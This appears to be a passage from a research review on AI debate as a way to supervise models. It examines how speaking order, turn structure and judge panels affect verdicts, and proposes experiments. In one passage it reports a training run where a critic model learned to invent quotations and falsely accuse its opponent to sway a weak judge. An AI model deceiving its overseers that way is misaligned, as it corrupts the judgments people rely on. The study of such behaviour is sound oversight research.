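The researchers could have tested the effect of order directly by showing each debate both ways. Each debater wrote a rebuttal to a fixed outline of the opponent's claim, not to the opponent's actual words, so the two sides could have swapped places without making the debate incoherent. The second speaker also could not tailor a reply to what the first had written, so any effect of order on these participants came from the sequence in which they read the arguments. A preference for the first speaker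 would then be the opposite of the recency effect that most experimenters have found in mock jurors.

### When the debaters themselves vote

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, also found an advantage for speaking first, but their debates had no judge. Three AI models discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds, speaking in a fixed order, and could change their answers. The majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. Two of the models were copies of a weaker model and the third was stronger. The researchers tried ten such combinations on 798 questions, with the stronger model speaking either first or last.

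They measured the stronger model's influence on questions where it and the weaker model had given different answers when asked alone and the group eventually adopted one of those answers. The group adopted the stronger model's answer 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Speaking order had a much smaller effect on accuracy, which was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last.

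In these discussions, the speaking order changes what the participants say and how they vote. Only the first speaker answers without having seen anyone else's opinion. A stronger model that speaks last may give in if the other two already agree. Two further results fit this explanation. The stronger model lost less influence by speaking last when it was much better than the others. When the researchers told a stronger model that spoke last to be less agreeable, its influence rose by about 10 points and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

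In AI debate as a method of supervision, the debaters must keep arguing for their assigned answers and have no vote, and the judge reads both sides before deciding. The first speaker therefore can't win by converting the opponent. For this reason, the results of Xu and colleagues do not show that a judge would favour the first speaker. Their results are more like those of the experiment with evenly split mock juries, in which earlier votes swayed jurors who voted later. A similar effect could occur in a panel of AI judges who give their opinions one after another.

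Opinions that a model reads later can instead have more influence on the outcome. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found this effect when they took opinions that models had written independently and changed their order in the text that the models then read.

### GPT and the order of legal evidence

The clearest comparison of people and models comes from *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), though it does not involve a debate. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the six Polish criminal cases from the experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, with either the incriminating or the exonerating part first. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, either only at the end or also after the first part. The researchers ran 720 trials with each model under the basic instructions.

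Both models rated guilt higher when the incriminating part came last, as people had. The table shows how much higher the average final rating was in that order.

| | Final rating only | Interim rating as well |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to order as people were, while GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive. The gap of 0.23 is small enough to be due to chance, because the researchers randomly assigned cases to the two orders and some cases looked much more incriminating than others. The evidence that order affected GPT-5.2 comes mainly from the trials with an interim rating.

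Asking for an interim rating increased the effect of order in all three groups, but in different ways. People's final ratings moved towards the part they had read last. GPT-4o gave higher guilt ratings in both orders, while GPT-5.2 did so mainly when the incriminating part came last. Asking a model judge for a running opinion may therefore shift its verdict towards one side as well as increase the effect of order.

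Bessis and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by telling the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their ratings. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect of order by about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its ratings increased the effect by about 0.4 points. None of the instructions eliminated the effect in either model. The researchers did not test whether having the models write out their reasoning first would change it.

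Neither part of a case contains a rebuttal of the other, so the two parts resemble first-round arguments in a simultaneous debate. This makes the experiment a good test of reading order alone. But hundreds of trials with the same six summaries give precise averages only for those six cases, and they do not show how the models would respond to two debaters trying to persuade them.

### People and models as judges

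The experiments differ both in who makes the decision and in what changes position:

| Experiment | Who decides | What changes position | Which position gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | The two sides of a simultaneous debate | Either the first or the second |
| Kenton and colleagues | Four AI models | The correct and incorrect answers | Often one of them, with no significant change in average accuracy |
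| Carro and colleagues | One AI model | The model that opens a sequential debate | Second, but it may have had the easier side |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 people | The side accusing the culprit, fixed within each story | First, but the stories may explain it |
| Xu and colleagues | The three debating models, by vote | The strongest model | First |
| Bessis and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | Evidence of guilt and of innocence | Last |

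Khan and colleagues had both people and AI models judge debates, but the preference they reported for one position was the models'. In the table, only Liu and colleagues' result concerns people judging AI debates, and it does not establish which position helps a debater. The gap they found is large enough to justify repeating the experiment with many more stories and with every debate shown in both orders. Research on mock jurors is not a safe substitute, because most of it suggests that what jurors hear last has more influence, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants leaned towards the first speaker.

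The evidence about AI models is better. Their judgments can change when the same material is presented in a different order, even if neither side has had a chance to reply. The direction of this effect varies between experiments, so a designer can't assume that a model judge will favour the last speaker. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also differed, which is a reason to test each new judge instead of relying on results from an older one.

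It is still unclear how much a debater gains from seeing the opponent's latest argument before replying. The debates that Kenton and colleagues ran could be used to estimate this. The judge read Alice before Bob in both formats, so any gain from being read last should be about the same in each. If Bob won more often in sequential debates, where he could reply to Alice's latest argument, the difference would measure what he gained from doing so. Kenton and colleagues compared the two formats by the judges' accuracy, which does not show how often Bob won in each.

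## Should AI debaters speak in turn or at the same time?

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of sequential and simultaneous debate and found no significant difference in judges' accuracy. A designer therefore has to choose on other grounds, such as each format's cost and the judge's likely biases. Jury research is the largest body of evidence on those biases, but some of its findings do not apply to debate judges.

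### Which jury findings apply to a debate judge?

Jurors have to remember testimony, but debate judges can usually reread the transcript, so findings that depend on forgetting should not carry over to debate. These include most of the recency effect in Costabile and Klein's experiment, and Miller and Campbell's finding that a week's delay can favour one side. Rereading may be why Imhoff and Nickolaus found almost no order effect. It is less likely to prevent predecisional distortion or coherence shifts, because these change what a reader thinks an argument shows. Both effects appeared in people who had the case in writing.

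A debate judge also decides within minutes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used debates of three rounds with at most 100 words per turn, or about 600 words in all. Fatigue and long gaps between the two sides hardly matter in a text that short. The brief written cases used in juror experiments are quite a good model of such a debate, though they represent a three-week trial poorly. Most of those experiments found recency when the evidence conflicted, so a designer has some reason to expect it in human judges. But they mostly changed the order of separate pieces of evidence, not of arguments that answer each other, and the people who judged debates for Liu and colleagues seemed to favour the first speaker.

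If the judge is an AI model, we cannot infer even the direction of an order effect from jury research. Carro and colleagues showed several models the same simultaneous debates in both orders. Before reading a debate, the small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B chose the correct statement 74% and 72% of the time. Afterwards, Llama was right in 83% of debates when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Both models chose the side they read first about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers tested with beliefs supplied in its instructions, showed no reliable preference for the first or second side. GPT-4o tended to favor the side it read second on the Polish criminal cases.

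Many debates also concern questions that involve no story, such as whether a computer program works. A debater can't make such a case more convincing by supplying a motive or putting events in chronological order, so Pennington and Hastie's results on story order should not apply. Coherence shifts may still occur, since Holyoak and Simon's students changed their views on abstract points such as whether the Internet resembles a newspaper.

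On technical questions, the judge can often check a claim instead of deciding whom to believe. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. The judges in those three pairings nearly always checked the solution themselves, while the judges in the other two checked less often when they had a critic's opinion to rely on. For one of these two judges, gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved checking fell from at least 67% without a critic to at most 31% with one. The critics in these two pairings were also no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions.

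### What each design gains and costs

The table compares four designs. A ban on late evidence and a debate that the judge ends can each go with either speaking order.

| Design | What goes unanswered | How to balance the order | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous rounds | Each side's last argument | The judge reads the same words with the sides swapped | Fewer replies, so a shallower argument |
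| Sequential rounds | The second speaker's last argument | The debaters argue each question afresh in both orders | Twice as many debates, with different content |
| No new evidence in the final round | Comments on evidence the judge has already seen | Depends on the speaking order | Excludes late but relevant facts |
| The judge decides when to end | Whatever came last, but no debater can plan for it | Depends on the speaking order | The judge may stop too soon |

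#### Simultaneous rounds, with the sides swapped

Simultaneous debate treats the two sides alike, and balancing the order in which the judge reads them takes only a second reading. Carro and colleagues chose it because a judge in their earlier experiment had favoured the second speaker in sequential debates, although that speaker may have had the easier side to argue.

Their results suggest that simultaneous debates can help people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about ten scientific and technological developments. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people, but their main result comes from 92 who answered a question alone, before and after reading a debate about it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people corrected a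 wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49% while their confidence rose sharply.

The improvement among the 92 people is unlikely to be due to chance. But with so few people, a final accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to 68%, so they may have done no better than guessing. They also started low, partly because the researchers balanced the sample so that about half held a false belief about the general topic. Every debate was simultaneous, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse with a sequential one.

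#### Sequential rounds, in both orders

Sequential debate can narrow a broad disagreement to a point the judge can check. However, the designer has to run every question twice, and in each debate one side still has an argument that nobody answers.

That unanswered argument can do harm when the judge is weak. In one version of their 2026 training experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic, which spoke last, learned to invent quotations and to falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, the judge stayed more reliable during training, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and no reply.

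This gives some support to Mitchell's suspicion that a turn the other side can't answer helps bad arguments most. However, the solver used its replies partly to make accusations in capital letters, and the experiment did not separate the benefit of answering the critic from the benefit of speaking last. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference. Similarly, when Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time in the pairings where debate helped. A judge that can check claims for itself may therefore gain little from extra rounds.

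#### A final round without new evidence

A debater who saves a decisive fact for the final turn leaves the opponent no chance to dispute it. Liu and colleagues prevented this by letting debaters use their rebuttals to reinterpret the evidence but not to add to it. They applied the rule to every debate, so their experiment doesn't show how much the rule helps.

In a sequential debate, the rule against late evidence partly moves the second speaker's advantage to an earlier round. Whoever speaks second in the last round that allows evidence can still introduce a fact after the opponent's final chance to produce one, although the opponent can now comment on it. The rule works better in a simultaneous debate, because both sides produce their last evidence together and then both comment. The drawback is that an honest debater may be unable to present the fact that would expose a late lie. Someone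 also has to decide what counts as new evidence, which is easiest when the evidence consists of quotations from a fixed document, because software can check them.

#### A debate that ends when the judge chooses

Debaters can plan for a last word only if they know which turn will be last. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge decided after each round whether to continue, so the debaters had to argue as though a reply might follow. The debaters were people, mostly from a university debate team, who argued about science-fiction stories the judge had not read. They wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then took turns.

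The judge gave a probability for each answer before the debate and again after every round. The final score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge continued the debate. Doubling that probability therefore raised the score by 1 point, enough to offset the penalty for 20 more rounds.

Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to end a debate. The judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates, which lasted 2.7 rounds on average. They were right 74% of the time when they questioned a single human adviser instead. But the experiment included no debates of fixed length, so it doesn't show whether letting judges end the debate was an advantage.

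One danger is that a judge ends the debate before anyone can answer the argument that decided it. Of the debates that judges got wrong, 25% ended this way after a single round, and 8% ended this way when the judge changed sides and stopped immediately. These percentages imply only about six debates and two debates, respectively. Judges may stop early partly because they are overconfident, since those who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

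Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first and whenever the judge changes their mind, or rewarding correct verdicts more. The extra round directly prevents last-minute swings, but it makes debates longer, and the number of rounds would need a limit in case a judge keeps changing sides.

### What running both orders can and can't fix

Suppose two AI systems hold sequential debates on a set of questions with known answers. They debate each question twice, and each side opens once. These are invented results:

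| Result of the two debates | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The true side wins both | 56% |
| The true side wins only when it speaks second | 18% |
| The true side wins only when it speaks first | 6% |
| The true side loses both | 20% |

The true side wins 62% of the debates in which it speaks first (56 + 6) and 74% of those in which it speaks second (56 + 18). With counterbalancing, each side speaks second in half the debates, so accuracy is 68% and neither side gains an average advantage from speaking second.

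But the verdict still flips on 24% of the questions, which adds noise to any reward used to train the debaters. If the designer rewards each debate separately, a debater arguing for the false answer wins one of the two debates on each of these questions. If the designer averages the two verdicts, each answer gets half the reward, so the debaters learn nothing from these questions about which answer is true.

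The designer could instead keep only the questions on which both debates have the same winner. The true side wins 56 of every 76 of these, so accuracy rises to 74%. The other 20 verdicts are wrong in both orders, so comparing the orders does not reveal the errors. The designer also loses nearly a quarter of the questions, probably the closest ones, on which a good training signal may be most valuable.

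Some flips are due to chance rather than order, since two debates on the same question can end differently even if the same side opens both. If chance explained all the flips, the true side would win only as second speaker about as often as it won only as first speaker, or 12% each instead of 18% and 6%. The designer would have to repeat some debates in the same order to find out how many flips chance produces. Chance flips are less of a problem in simultaneous debate, where the judge reads identical words both times.

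### One final verdict or running estimates?

A judge who can end the debate has to form an opinion while it is still going on. The response-mode experiments suggest that stating opinions along the way can increase recency effects, which would help whoever speaks last. But debaters can use the judge's running estimates to see what the judge still doubts, and researchers can use them to check whether the judge is still changing sides at the end.

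If the judge is a model, one copy can estimate the probabilities after every round while another copy, which never sees those estimates, reads the finished debate and gives a single verdict. With human judges, different people could do the two jobs. The person estimating the probabilities, rather than the person giving the verdict, would then decide when the debate ends, but a last-minute swing in those estimates would matter less.

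### Does a panel of judges help?

Averaging the votes of a panel reduces random variation, but it can't correct a bias that all the members share. In the training experiment, Kenton and colleagues sampled the same judge model eight times for each debate and averaged the votes. The arguments were in the same order each time, so averaging couldn't correct a bias caused by that order.

Suppose that, purely because of reading order, a judge is right 62% of the time when the true side comes first and 74% when it comes second. If three such judges make independent errors and vote, the majority is right 67.7% of the time in the first case and 83.2% in the second. Voting improves average accuracy but widens the gap between the orders from 12 points to more than 15. If the judges don't all read the same order, the majority is right 73.3% of the time when two of the three read the true side first,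 and 78.6% when two read it second. Mixing the orders cuts the gap to about 5 points, and is easy to do when the debate is simultaneous.

Carro and colleagues compared voting with deliberation among people. They simulated votes by afterwards sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority answer was right in 43% of these groups before the debate and 63% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 46% and 65%. In the deliberation experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Individually, 52% were right before the debate, 63% after reading it and 62% after the discussion, although the discussion made them more confident.

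Simple majority voting and deliberation ended at almost the same accuracy. Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains, but simple majority voting gained more than deliberation only because it started lower. The better argument for voting is that it takes less effort, since the judges don't have to meet.

Deliberation had mixed effects on model judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-member panels that mixed models, but not in panels of seven identical models. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain the difference. The researchers had instructed all these judges to hold either a true or a false belief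 about the topic, which kept accuracy low and may have made the judges behave unusually. They did not test having different models vote without discussion, which would avoid the pressure to conform and some shared errors.

### What would settle the choice?

For now, simultaneous debate with the sides swapped is the better default when two debaters defend fixed answers. It is easier to balance, and there is no good evidence that it makes judges less accurate. Sequential debate is worth the extra work when each challenge determines what the next claim should be, as in the dispute about counting primes. It is necessary when one side has to criticize the other's solution.

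A better answer requires debaters trained for the format they use, because untrained models may not make good use of the last word or a chance to reply. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that some models argue better in one format than in the other, so a test with a single untrained model could favour one format by accident. Researchers could train two copies of the same model, one in each format, with the same computing budget. The copies would then debate questions with known answers, some about events and some technical, and each answer would come first half the time. New judges, both people and models, would give one final verdict per debate.

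If accuracy is around 70%, the researchers would need about 1,300 independent verdicts per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They should report how often the true side wins from each position as well as the average, and repeat some debates in the same order to measure how often verdicts flip by chance. If sequential debate were more accurate averaged over both orders, using the same total resources, designers should prefer it even though one side gets the last word. If accuracy were equal but sequential verdicts flipped more often, simultaneous debate would give a less noisy training signal.
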